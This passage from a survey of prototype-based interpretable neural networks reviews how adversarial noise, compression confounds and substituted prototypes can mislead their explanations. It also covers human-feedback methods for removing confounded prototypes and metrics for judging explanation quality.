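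These prototypes are learned slots that are not projected onto training examples, so they do not correspond to particular training cases. The passages that activate a prototype are illustrations found afterwards, which leaves "this looks like that" without a fixed example for comparison. The claim that prototypes determine the decision holds only in a weaker form. Blocking one can change the output, but information also flows around the channels and through other layers, and there is no final sum that separates each prototype's contribution. The write gate shows which tokens entered a channel, though in later layers a token's vector already contains information from earlier words. Tests with people, rather than GPT-5.1's ratings, are needed to establish whether people would recognise the themes or judge the model's output better by seeing them.

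Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, stay closer to case-based explanation. Their model, PRISM, keeps ordinary attention and puts its prototypes at the end. It approximates the last hidden vector z by a weighted sum of a few prototypes and keeps the remainder r, so the scores for the next token are

$$W z = W r + \sum_i a_i\, W p_i$$

Here W is the matrix that turns a vector into token scores, and aᵢ is the similarity to prototype pᵢ. Two loss terms, like those in Li and colleagues' autoencoder, pull prototypes and training contexts towards each other. A reader can look up the training contexts near each active prototype, but PRISM has no projection step, so a prototype need not equal a real case. PRISM models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters either beat comparable ordinary models or came within 2.5 points of their average accuracy.

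Unlike the Prototype Transformer, PRISM writes a token's score as a sum of prototype contributions and a remainder, r. This sum would be exact for any set of vectors, because r is defined as whatever they leave out. If prototypes contribute 5 of a token's 8 points, the other 3 come from the remainder, which is not linked to any examples. Training penalises a large remainder but does not force it to zero, so an explanation is complete only to the extent that the remainder is small for that prediction.

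## Perturbed images, substituted prototypes and hidden triggers

Small changes to an image can alter a prototype network's explanation without altering its prediction. Zheng and colleagues showed this in 2019 on the autoencoder model of Li and colleagues, which classifies handwritten digits by their distances from 15 prototypes. They searched for changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, that moved a digit away from its own class's prototypes but left the predicted label correct.

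One handwritten 2 was originally 0.23 from the nearest prototype of a 2. After the image was altered, the nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, and the nearest 2 was at 1.12, but the network still classified the digit as a 2. In four of the five examples that Zheng and colleagues print, the altered digit's nearest prototype belonged to the wrong class. Over the whole test set, the altered digits were about as far from the prototypes of the closest wrong class as from those of the right one.

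A reader who saw only the nearest prototype would conclude that the digit is a 2 because it resembles a 0. Earlier work on self-explaining models tried to keep explanations stable by requiring that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the final weights. Li and colleagues' network meets this requirement because its final weights are constant, but its explanations are still unstable because of the encoder, which the requirement does not cover.

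### A head prototype that matches a stomach

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) ran similar tests on ProtoPNet. They argue that its explanations make sense only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. One experiment tested whether patches that the network matches must look alike to people, and another tested the converse.

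For the first, they trained ProtoPNets on CUB and added noise to correctly classified photographs, changing each colour value by at most 8/255 (about 3% of the range), too little for a person to notice. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph but the stomach in the altered one, with a higher score, and the model still predicted the correct species.

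Hoffmann and colleagues then tried, for each of 200 photographs, to move the matches of the five highest-scoring prototypes to other patches, and counted a success if at least one moved. They succeeded for 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34. This count is generous, because four of the five matches could stay in place and the new patch didn't have to be as absurd as a stomach. Still, a better drawing method would not solve the problem, because the highest score itself moves to another cell. The spatial misalignment benchmark, in contrast, leaves the pixels inside the box unchanged.

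Hoffmann and colleagues concede that this result is not very surprising, since neural networks are generally vulnerable to such noise. When they instead chose noise that would change the predicted species, the same networks' accuracy fell to 0%.

### Compression as an invisible confound

The second experiment uses JPEG compression rather than specially crafted noise. This compression shrinks image files by discarding detail, which leaves faint traces that people rarely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and strongly compressed all their training photographs. Something similar could happen by accident if, for example, a hospital collected images of different diseases from different sources.

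| Backbone | Accuracy with the same species compressed | Accuracy with no compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both tests, so the whole drop comes from the species with compressed training photographs. Since those species make up about half of the test set, their accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. The accuracies in the middle column are 3 to 5 points higher than those of ProtoPNets trained on ordinary photographs, presumably because compression revealed which half of the species a bird belonged to.

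The explanations did not reveal this. They showed plausible pairs of bird parts for the compressed photographs, but the scores dropped sharply for the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same. The order of the best-matching prototypes also changed, so the network had not lowered all its scores by the same amount. A good map can highlight a local confound, such as a yellow square on a stop sign, but compression affects the whole photograph, so a box around a wing cannot show that the match depends on compression.

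### Bird species recognised by car parts

Baniecki and Biecek changed the prototypes instead of the images. They trained ProtoViT, the transformer model with flexible prototypes, to classify birds and then replaced its prototypes with vectors from photographs of cars. In another version, they took the replacements from 13 kinds of bird that are not in CUB. They refitted the last layer after each replacement. The table gives the average accuracy on CUB over five runs.

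| Backbone | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

Substituting car prototypes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points with CaiT-XXS-24, 2.5 with DeiT-Small and 6.7 with DeiT-Tiny, the smallest of the three. With CaiT-XXS-24, accuracy was about the same whether the replacements showed birds or cars. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that prototypes represent what they depict. A network can identify a least auklet partly because the bird's eye matches a headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4.

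Baniecki and Biecek, however, chose the car patches most similar to the original prototypes in latent space. When they instead randomly assigned car photographs to species and used them in the ordinary projection step, accuracy was about 9 points lower on average. Much of the information learned from birds probably survived in the positions of the new vectors, although the pictures attached to them showed cars.

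Refitting the last layer also matters because it can compensate for errors that the replacement introduces. Suppose each latent patch were a single number, 0.2 for sparrow heads and 0.4 for finch heads. A car prototype at 1.0 would be 0.8 away from the sparrow heads and 0.6 away from the finch heads. The car resembles neither bird, but a refitted layer could still use the difference in distance to tell them apart, with the prototype serving only as a fixed reference point.

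Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". This experiment does not support so strong a claim. It shows that someone with full access to a model can attach misleading pictures to it, but that does not make the original pictures misleading. An honestly trained prototype comes from a photograph of the right species, and its matches may well depend on the part it shows. The experiment does mean that accuracy is not enough to show this dependence, so it has to be tested another way, such as by altering the depicted part and checking whether the score changes.

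Inspecting the matches also provides only weak evidence. Some of the car pairs seem reasonable, such as blue feathers with blue paintwork or a black wing with a black car door. Colour may have driven those matches, but people who expect a resemblance also tend to find one. Cars look out of place in a bird classifier, but prototypes from the wrong birds would be much harder to spot, especially if the display showed only small patches.

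### Concealed causes and unfamiliar images

Using PIP-Nets for skin lesions and bone X-rays, Baniecki and Biecek also found that someone can tamper with a model so that its explanation does not reveal what caused a prediction to change.

The same experiments cast doubt on PIP-Net's reported ability to leave unfamiliar images unclassified. When Baniecki and Biecek gave bird photographs to their medical PIP-Nets, the models treated about 65% of the birds as familiar, on average, and never abstained. These models had only two classes each, so the result may not apply to PIP-Nets trained on many species. But a hospital could not assume that its model would reject an unsuitable image.

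### Whether prototypes make predictions more stable

In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) found that ProtoPNets were as vulnerable to adversarial images as ordinary networks, judged by accuracy alone. This is discouraging for the hope that prototype networks would be harder to fool because an attacker would have to manipulate the explanation as well as the label.

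ProtoPNet was also fragile on a table of website features used to detect phishing. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026), the share of its predictions that an attack could change rose from 6.8% to 84.15% as the permitted perturbation grew from 0.01 to 0.3. For XSEC, the paper's own prototype model, the share rose from 5.75% to 52.15%. XSEC learns which features each prototype should use, which may explain part of the difference, but the paper does not test this separately.

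The evidence from text is more favourable to prototype models but less settled. In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) added prototypes to three language models and altered film reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries with typos and synonyms meant to preserve their meaning. When they searched for alterations to fool each model, the prototype versions always did better than the plain ones. For BERT on film reviews, one kind of attack succeeded 99.9% of the time against the plain model and 79.8% against the prototype version.

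The study also tested all the models on a fixed collection of altered texts that had fooled other models. With the settings that gave the best robustness, the prototype versions were more accurate than the plain models in 93.7% of comparisons. Averaged over all settings, they were ahead in 31.2%. The study's options allow up to 270 combinations of settings for each language model, and the best of many attempts tends to look good partly by chance. Training the plain models on altered texts worked better than adding prototypes in 71.2% of comparisons, though it required extra data.

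Clustering texts strongly around the prototypes made the models less robust, as did using only two prototypes. Clustering is meant to make prototypes representative of real examples, so that goal conflicts with robustness.

In one case, the explanation did help to diagnose a mistake. Sourati and colleagues' model correctly classified an entry about Saint Eigrad as a person. After an alteration changed "saint" to "street", the model classified the entry as a place. Its two most influential prototypes also changed from people to places, so a reader could see what had gone wrong. Yordanov and colleagues report that, overall, prototypes helped keep their language model stable under typos and synonyms.

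### Training on altered images

Adversarial training adds deliberately perturbed images to the training process. Hoffmann and colleagues used it on ProtoPNet, then repeated their attempts to move the matches:

| Backbone and training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Photographs with a moved match |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
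| ResNet-34, standard | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

The matches became much more stable, but accuracy fell by about 20 points, a loss few users would accept. Roughly a third of the photographs were still vulnerable.

The compression problem was much easier to fix. Hoffmann and colleagues gave each training photograph a 50% chance of being compressed, regardless of species, so compression no longer carried information about the label. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs was 76.3% to 77.7%, close to that of ProtoPNets trained on ordinary photographs, and it fell by less than two percentage points when photographs of half the species were compressed. The scores of the best-matching prototypes also became more consistent, though not completely so. This remedy works only if someone suspects the confound beforehand.

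PIP-Net has a related defence built in, because its pretraining uses altered images. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, PIP-Net's prototypes changed least in location and activation when images were mildly altered. Pruning made ProtoPNet's prototypes slightly steadier but did not make its classifications more robust.

Another approach is to limit how far a change can spread. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a vision transformer that does this by keeping the contributions of different parts separate. When the researchers replaced one part with the same part from another class, the contribution of every other part changed by at most 0.044. The swapped-in part pointed to the new class in 57% to 80% of cases and to the original class in at most 0.5%. The test used visible swaps, so it does not establish that the model would resist faint noise.

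### Tracing prototypes to their sources

Projection lets an auditor detect when a displayed picture does not belong to its prototype. If a ProtoPNet comes with a record of each prototype's source photograph and grid cell, the auditor can run the photograph through the backbone and check that the vector at that cell equals the stored one. The auditor must also check that the photograph comes from the training data and has the right label, because a vector from a photograph of a car would pass the first check if the record listed that photograph.

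Baniecki and Biecek did not test such an audit, so its practical value is unknown. It would not detect that a prototype with a genuine source depends on compression, and it cannot be used on PIP-Net, which has no projected vectors to compare. Looking through all the prototypes of a tampered PIP-Net did not immediately reveal the tampering either.

### Named concepts as an alternative

Baniecki and Biecek suggest considering concept bottleneck models where security matters. These models first predict concepts that people have named, such as "red throat", and then predict the class from those concepts. They have no prototypes to replace, and a person can compare a named concept directly with the image. However, someone usually has to label the concepts.

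However, predictions of named concepts can also be unstable. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) found that small perturbations could add or remove concepts without changing the predicted class. In a knee X-ray, for example, the model could predict severe bone spurs while its overall disease grade stayed the same. Zheng and colleagues found the same kind of failure with digits. Sinha and colleagues also found that concepts were more vulnerable when the model learned them together with the final task than when it learned them first. They propose a form of adversarial training, which they report makes the concepts more robust.

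*Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) described hidden tampering with concept bottleneck models and proposed a defence, although Baniecki and Biecek later wrote that no work on this threat existed. Named concepts therefore don't make a model immune to attack, but they do make its explanations easier to check. If a model reports bone spurs, a radiologist can look at the image and see that they are missing, whereas a similarity score between two patches gives the radiologist nothing so definite to check.

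## Removing misleading prototypes with human feedback

A radiologist who sees that an X-ray matched a prototype of a hospital's marker can object to that prototype without knowing how the network works. An ordinary classifier that relied on the same marker would give the radiologist nothing as specific to reject. Other methods use human feedback on individual images. IAIA-BL, an earlier extension of ProtoPNet, uses training images on which someone has marked the relevant pixels, and penalises prototypes that respond elsewhere. Unlike these markings, which each apply to one image, an objection to a prototype applies to every image it matches.

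### Why deletion fails

In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022) explain why deleting a prototype that a person objects to is an unreliable fix. If the rest of the network keeps training, another prototype can learn the same confound. If only the final layer is refitted, the remaining prototypes may not be good enough to replace the deleted one, because a network that can rely on a strong confound tends to learn little else. The remaining prototypes can also encode the confound themselves. In Gautam and colleagues' stop sign example, the eight prototypes left after the deletion still carried information about the yellow square.

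### Forbidden patches

Bontempelli and colleagues' method, ProtoPDebug, keeps a record of what people reject. For each prototype, a person looks at the training images that match it best, five for birds and ten for X-rays. If a match shows a confound, the software cuts out the highlighted region and adds its vector to a list of forbidden patches, either for one class or for all. The person can also approve good matches, which go on a second list. The network then trains further with two extra loss terms:

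$$L_{\mathrm{forget}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \max_{p \in P_k,\ f \in F_k} s(p, f), \qquad L_{\mathrm{remember}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \min_{p \in P_k,\ v \in V_k} s(p, v)$$

K is the number of classes and s is ProtoPNet's similarity score. For class k, P_k is the set of prototypes, F_k the set of forbidden patches, and V_k the set of approved patches. The person then inspects the new prototypes, and the cycle repeats until none of them looks confounded.

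Suppose the albatross class has two prototypes, at squared distances of 0.01 and 0.5 from a forbidden patch of sea, which give similarity scores of 4.62 and 1.10. The forgetting term counts only the higher score, so training pushes the first prototype away from the sea. If the second later drifts close enough to have the highest score, the penalty applies to it instead, whereas deleting the first prototype would not penalize the second for drifting there.

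The remembering term is cruder because it takes the lowest score over all pairs of prototypes and approved patches. It rewards a class when every prototype matches every approved patch, which could make the prototypes alike. Bontempelli and colleagues left the term out of the bird experiments and gave it a small weight in the last round of the X-ray experiments.

According to an appendix to the first version of the paper, Bontempelli and colleagues switched off projection in these experiments because it tended to pull prototypes towards confounds. The real patch nearest to a half-corrected prototype may still show sea. Without projection, the picture shown to the reviewer only closely matches the stored vector.

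### Planted squares, natural backgrounds and X-rays

In a controlled test with five bird species, Bontempelli and colleagues added a coloured square to every training photograph of three of the species, using a different colour for each. The test photographs had no squares. With one example of each square as feedback, ProtoPDebug performed as well as a ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs. IAIA-BL did no better than the uncorrected network when it had three annotated images, and it still performed worse than the ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs when every training image was annotated. ProtoPDebug sometimes learned to use water, which the feedback had not ruled out.

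The next test used confounds already present in CUB. Bontempelli and colleagues trained a network on 20 species whose classification depended heavily on the background and collected feedback on the five worst affected. They then tested it on photographs with the birds moved onto the backgrounds of other species, so a network that relied on the background would make mistakes.

In each round, ten people recruited online judged whether the highlighted patches showed part of a bird or only background. A patch went on the forbidden list if at least eight people called it background. The ten took six seconds per image on average and agreed 96% of the time. With two prototypes per species and five images per prototype, each person spent about five minutes on a round.

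The first prototypes showed branches for two species and sky for another. After the first correction, the network mostly stopped using these but learned a new confound, the sea behind the black-footed albatross. The reviewers accepted every prototype after two rounds of corrections.

| Species | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 |
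| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Most of the gain came from two species. The seaside sparrow hardly improved, although the share of its prototypes' strongest activation that fell on the bird rose from 79% to 95%. Evidently, a prototype can activate on the bird without responding to features that identify the species.

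The third test was to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Earlier work had found that classifiers trained on these images relied on annotations and on traces of how the images were taken. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and forbade only obvious confounds, such as arms and areas outside the body. No radiologist had said which parts of the lungs the network should use. On X-rays from other collections, F1 rose substantially, from 0.26 to 0.54, but remained far too low for diagnosis.

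### Learning what people prefer

ProtoPDebug uses yes-or-no feedback. In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023), a different team from the Li and colleagues who built the autoencoder network, use ratings from 1 to 5 instead. Online workers rated how well the highlighted region overlapped the bird, and could add or subtract a point depending on how characteristic the body part was. The researchers collected ratings for 700 prototype-image pairs, with six workers per pair, and used 500 of the pairs to train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a match.

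The reward model learns from comparisons. If it gives two matches rewards of r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people prefer the first with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Rewards of 0.8 and 0.3, for example, give a probability of 62%. Pairing the 500 ratings produced about 49,000 comparisons, which made it possible to train a large network from so few ratings. The model ranked 90% of about 14,000 held-out comparisons correctly, though these all came from the other 200 ratings. Around 300 ratings seemed to be enough for similar results.

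The method, called R3, then changes an already trained ProtoPNet. Reweighting moves each poorly rated prototype to increase

$$\sum_i \frac{r(x_i, p)}{100\, d_i^2 + 1}$$

where the sum runs over training images of the prototype's class, r is the predicted reward and dᵢ is the distance from prototype p to the nearest latent patch of image xᵢ. If two images are equally distant and have rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, moving closer to the first increases the sum four times as much. This helps a prototype that is partly on the bird. It cannot rescue one that shows only foliage, because its nearest patches are foliage too and all have low rewards. Reselection therefore replaces the worst prototypes with randomly drawn training patches of the same class, accepting a patch only if its predicted reward is high enough. Finally, the whole network trains again with ProtoPNet's ordinary loss.

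The table shows accuracy on CUB with ten prototypes per species.

| Backbone | Original ProtoPNet | After changing the prototypes | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.6% | 50.4% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 78.7% | 58.1% | 80.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 56.4% | 80.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 54.7% | 80.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.8% | 62.8% | 79.5% |

Changing the prototypes without retraining lowered accuracy by 17 to 27 points, because the backbone and final layer were still fitted to the old ones. Retraining restored the lost accuracy and usually added a point or two, some of which may be due to the extra training. The average predicted reward rose from 0.47 to 0.58 when the prototypes were changed and was 0.60 after retraining, even though the retraining loss does not penalize the old confounds.

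The prototypes were chosen to score well on the reward model, so its scores are a biased measure of their quality. A separate measure, the share of the strongest activation that falls on the bird, rose from 73% to 87%. But these experiments do not test whether the network relies less on backgrounds, because CUB's standard test photographs have much the same backgrounds as the training ones. Li and colleagues also point out that their raters judged one image at a time, so a prototype could get high ratings while matching a head in one photograph and a wing in the next.

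### Many last layers at once

ProtoPDebug and R3 both require the network to train again after people have given their feedback. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) avoid this wait in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*. Their method, Proto-RSet, freezes the backbone and prototypes and describes the Rashomon set of final layers, meaning all those that would work nearly as well as the best one. Each prototype may count only towards its own class, which leaves 2,000 weights instead of 400,000 for a ProtoPNet of the original size. The set is approximately

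$$(w - w^*)^{\top} H\, (w - w^*) \le 2\big(\theta - \ell(w^*)\big)$$

Here w is the list of weights, w* is the best list, ℓ is the loss on the training images and θ is the highest loss allowed, usually 10% above the minimum. The matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from w*. The set is an ellipsoid. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which restricts the ellipsoid to a flat slice. Every point in that slice is an acceptable model without the prototype.

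Suppose a network has two prototypes, both best weights are 1, and the right-hand side is 0.5. H has ones on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere because the prototypes tend to match the same images. Setting the first weight to zero and leaving the second at 1 makes the left-hand side 1, which exceeds the limit. Raising the second weight to 1.8 lowers it to 0.36, so the first prototype can be removed. If the prototypes had less in common and the 0.8 were 0.2, the left-hand side could not fall below 0.96, and the software would report that the prototype cannot be removed within the limit. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' networks, removing a least auklet prototype raised the weight of another from 5.0 to 9.0.

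Computing the set took less than 20 minutes for each of 18 combinations of dataset and backbone, and removing a prototype took at most a few seconds. Removing as many as 100 randomly chosen prototypes did not reduce accuracy much.

Donnelly and colleagues also ran a user study. They added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species and asked people to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. The 31 participants in the analysis removed 81 prototypes each on average and took 34 minutes. The researchers then applied the same removals with other methods. The table gives the average computing time and the change in accuracy on photographs without squares, with standard deviations.

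| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the weights to zero | 0 minutes | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Refitting with a penalty on the removed weights | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

Refitting with a penalty was almost as accurate as Proto-RSet, but it can leave some weight on prototypes that the user wanted removed, while Proto-RSet guarantees a weight of zero. Proto-RSet did not make the classifier better at recognising birds without squares. A prototype for a square has little to match in those photographs, and a method that freezes the backbone and prototypes cannot learn the bird parts that the original model did not need when it could rely on the squares.

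The guarantee of accuracy also applies to the training images, including any confounds in them. The more a network depends on a confound, the more likely Proto-RSet is to report that the confound's prototype must stay. This may have happened with a classifier for seven kinds of skin lesion. Donnelly and colleagues judged ten of its 21 prototypes to be duplicates or to focus on something other than the lesion. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%, but Proto-RSet reported that the tenth was indispensable. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

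They got around this by adding 25 randomly chosen training patches as new prototypes. Nine of these showed mainly background, and removing them and the original ten left 27 prototypes and an accuracy of 70.4%. The unwanted prototypes could be replaced, but the backbone had not changed, so the new patches' vectors may contain some of the same unwanted information.

### Relabelling instead of removing

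*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) attaches named concepts to its prototypes, so a person who finds a picture of a 1 labelled as a 5 can correct the label instead of removing the prototype. In a test on coloured digits with deliberately wrong labels, removing the bad prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Wrong labels are easier to spot than confounds, because a person can see that the picture doesn't match the name.

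Networks that use named concepts without prototypes can take similar feedback. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), an expert marks each concept as one to keep or remove, and the model then retrains. Each choice applies to the whole task, so the expert cannot directly reject snow as evidence for a wolf while keeping it as evidence for winter. ProtoPDebug allows this because it keeps separate lists for each class.

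### Mistaken, hostile and overconfident reviewers

All this feedback depends on accurate pictures of the prototypes. Reviewers in all three ProtoPNet studies saw regions drawn from activation maps. Enlarging these maps can make a prototype that depends on the bird appear to show background, so a reviewer could forbid a useful feature. The swapped-background test is reassuring because it measured predictions rather than pictures, and the predictions improved. None of the three teams tested whether reviewers would make better corrections with more faithful maps. Reviewers also cannot object to a confound that no picture shows, such as the JPEG compression in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment.

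Elhadri and colleagues note that ProtoPDebug and R3 also require each prototype to have a single meaning, since a reviewer cannot sensibly accept or reject one that stands for a wing in some images and a branch in others. In a user study by Pardyl and colleagues, participants found the matching region 69% of the time for DisParQ, 60% for PIP-Net and 52% for a third method, which suggests how often people misread prototypes. Telling a bird from its background is easier, as the 96% agreement among Bontempelli and colleagues' reviewers shows, but many medical confounds will be less obvious.

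People make mistakes even when the instructions are simple. Donnelly and colleagues excluded 20 of the 51 people who completed their study because they had found at most two of the 27 clearly confounded prototypes or had removed more than two from photographs without squares. The remaining participants removed three times as many prototypes as the researchers considered clearly confounded. With Proto-RSet, this lowered accuracy by only half a point. With ProtoPDebug, the results of the same removals varied widely between participants and included some large losses.

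The effect of hostile feedback remains untested. Bontempelli and colleagues warn that a malicious reviewer could corrupt a model, and recommend giving access only to trusted people. Proto-RSet's limit on the loss would stop such a reviewer from ruining accuracy on the training data, but not from removing sound prototypes and keeping confounded ones that predict equally well.

Nobody has properly measured how much accuracy is lost by removing features that are useful but look odd to people. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model may penalise texture or contrast that helps to identify a bird. The skin-lesion classifier's fall to 57.9% shows how much accuracy can depend on one suspicious prototype, but not whether that prototype was a confound or a real sign of disease. Finding out would take a dermatologist's judgement and test images from another hospital, where a confound would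 probably no longer predict the diagnosis.

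## Measuring the quality of prototype explanations

User studies are slow and expensive, and their results depend on how researchers word the questions. Several teams have therefore designed scores that can be computed from a trained network and an annotated dataset. Some measure whether a prototype consistently matches the same part of an object, and others measure whether an explanation identifies the parts that affected the prediction.

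### Purity, consistency and stability

CUB's part annotations mark 15 body parts, such as the beak and the breast, with one point each. The purity metric used for PIP-Net is the share of a prototype's ten most similar image patches that contain the same part. If nine of the ten contain the beak, purity is 90%. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) cites a purity of up to 93% for PIP-Net on CUB. Michalski and colleagues use a stricter version, 1/k, where k is the number of different combinations of parts in the ten patches. If nine patches show a beak and an eye and the tenth shows only a beak, ordinary purity is 100% but the stricter version is 50%.

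Both versions look only at the best matches, so a prototype could have ten perfect patches and still match wings or twigs in most other photographs. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, instead use every test image of the prototype's class. They draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the highest point of the enlarged activation map and list the annotated parts inside it. Their two scores are

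$$S_{\mathrm{con}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_i a_{ji} \ge 0.8\Big], \qquad S_{\mathrm{sta}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{x \in I_j} \mathbb{1}\big[o_j(x) = o_j(x+\xi)\big]$$

Here M is the number of prototypes, I_j is the set of test images for prototype j, and a_ji is the share of those images in which the box contains part i. The list of parts in the box is o_j(x), ξ is random noise, and 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The consistency score is the share of prototypes whose box contains the same part in at least 80% of images. The stability score is the average share of images in which noise leaves the list of parts unchanged.

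Suppose a prototype's class has five test images:

| Image | Parts in the box | Parts in the box after adding noise | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beak, eye | Beak, eye | Yes |
| 2 | Eye, crown | Eye | No |
| 3 | Beak, eye | Beak, eye | Yes |
| 4 | Eye | Eye | Yes |
| 5 | Wing | Tail | No |

The eye is in the box in four of the five images, so the prototype just meets the 80% threshold for consistency. Its stability is 60% because the second and fifth images count equally as failures, although the box stays on the eye in the second and jumps from the wing to the tail in the fifth. The consistency threshold is also all-or-nothing. If each prototype in a network stayed on one part in 79% of images, the network's consistency score would be zero.

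### How the networks compared

Huang and colleagues calculated both scores on CUB for their own network and five earlier ones. One of the five, Deformable ProtoPNet, has prototypes made of several pieces that can shift position.

| Network | Consistency, ResNet-34 | Stability, ResNet-34 | Accuracy, ResNet-34 | Consistency, DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% | 18.8% |
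| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% | 21.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% | 40.6% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% | 46.7% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% | 72.0% |

ProtoPNet's consistency was between 15% and 32% on all five backbones, so most of its prototypes did not consistently match the same part. The formula assumes that each prototype belongs to one class, which is not true of ProtoTree or ProtoPool, so their scores may partly reflect how well the formula suits them.

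Most of the gain in consistency in Huang and colleagues' network came from simple changes. Replacing ProtoPNet's distance with a dot product, encouraging orthogonal prototypes and adjusting the settings raised consistency from 15.1% to 52.9% with ResNet-34. Scoring each class using only its own prototypes raised it to 67.5%. A loss that makes the deep layers preserve the spatial pattern of the shallow ones added the last three percentage points.

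Huang and colleagues also found that more accurate networks tended to have higher scores. But when they combined five ProtoTrees, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.2% while consistency rose only from 16.4% to 16.8%.

### Birds with removable parts

Consistency and stability describe where a prototype matches, not whether the match affects the prediction. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset for testing this effect. It contains computer-drawn birds of 50 invented species, each defined by a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Software can redraw a bird without its beak, and the resulting drop in the class score estimates the beak's importance. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so the redrawn image resembles the training data, whereas a photograph with the beak blacked out would not.

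The single-deletion test compares the explanation's ranking of the five parts with their ranking by how much the class score drops when each is removed. The score is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.5. If removing the beak, tail, wings, eyes and feet lowers the class score by 9, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, an explanation that swaps the beak and the tail but ranks the rest correctly scores 0.95. Another test, target sensitivity, uses explanations for two wrong species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird. It checks whether each explanation favours the parts its own species shares with the bird, and guessing would again average 0.5.

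ProtoPNet appeared to do very badly, scoring 0.24 for single deletion and 0.46 for target sensitivity. The first score corresponds to an average correlation of −0.52, which would mean the explanations tended to rank the parts backwards. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) traced the low scores to an error in the published code. It also replaced the boxes in the evaluation with ProtoPNet's activation maps, because a box can cover almost the whole bird even when the match is on one part.

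| Test | Published score | After fixing the code | With maps instead of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Target sensitivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Same prediction with only the important parts left | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Unimportant parts left out of the explanation | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The correction moves ProtoPNet from the bottom of the single-deletion ranking to near the top. BagNet, which had the best overall score of the 24 combinations of network and explanation method, scored 0.76 on this test. ProtoPNet's average across the three groups of tests rises from 0.48 to about 0.69, or 0.74 with maps, still well below BagNet's 0.90. Using maps lowers the score in the third row because the large boxes had marked too many parts as important, which made the prediction easier to preserve.

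Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 of ProtoPNet's matches. Only 510 touched the same kind of part as the prototype, 26.3% touched no part, and 18.5% covered four or five parts. These counts also depend on how the software draws the matching region, but the published correction does not cover them.

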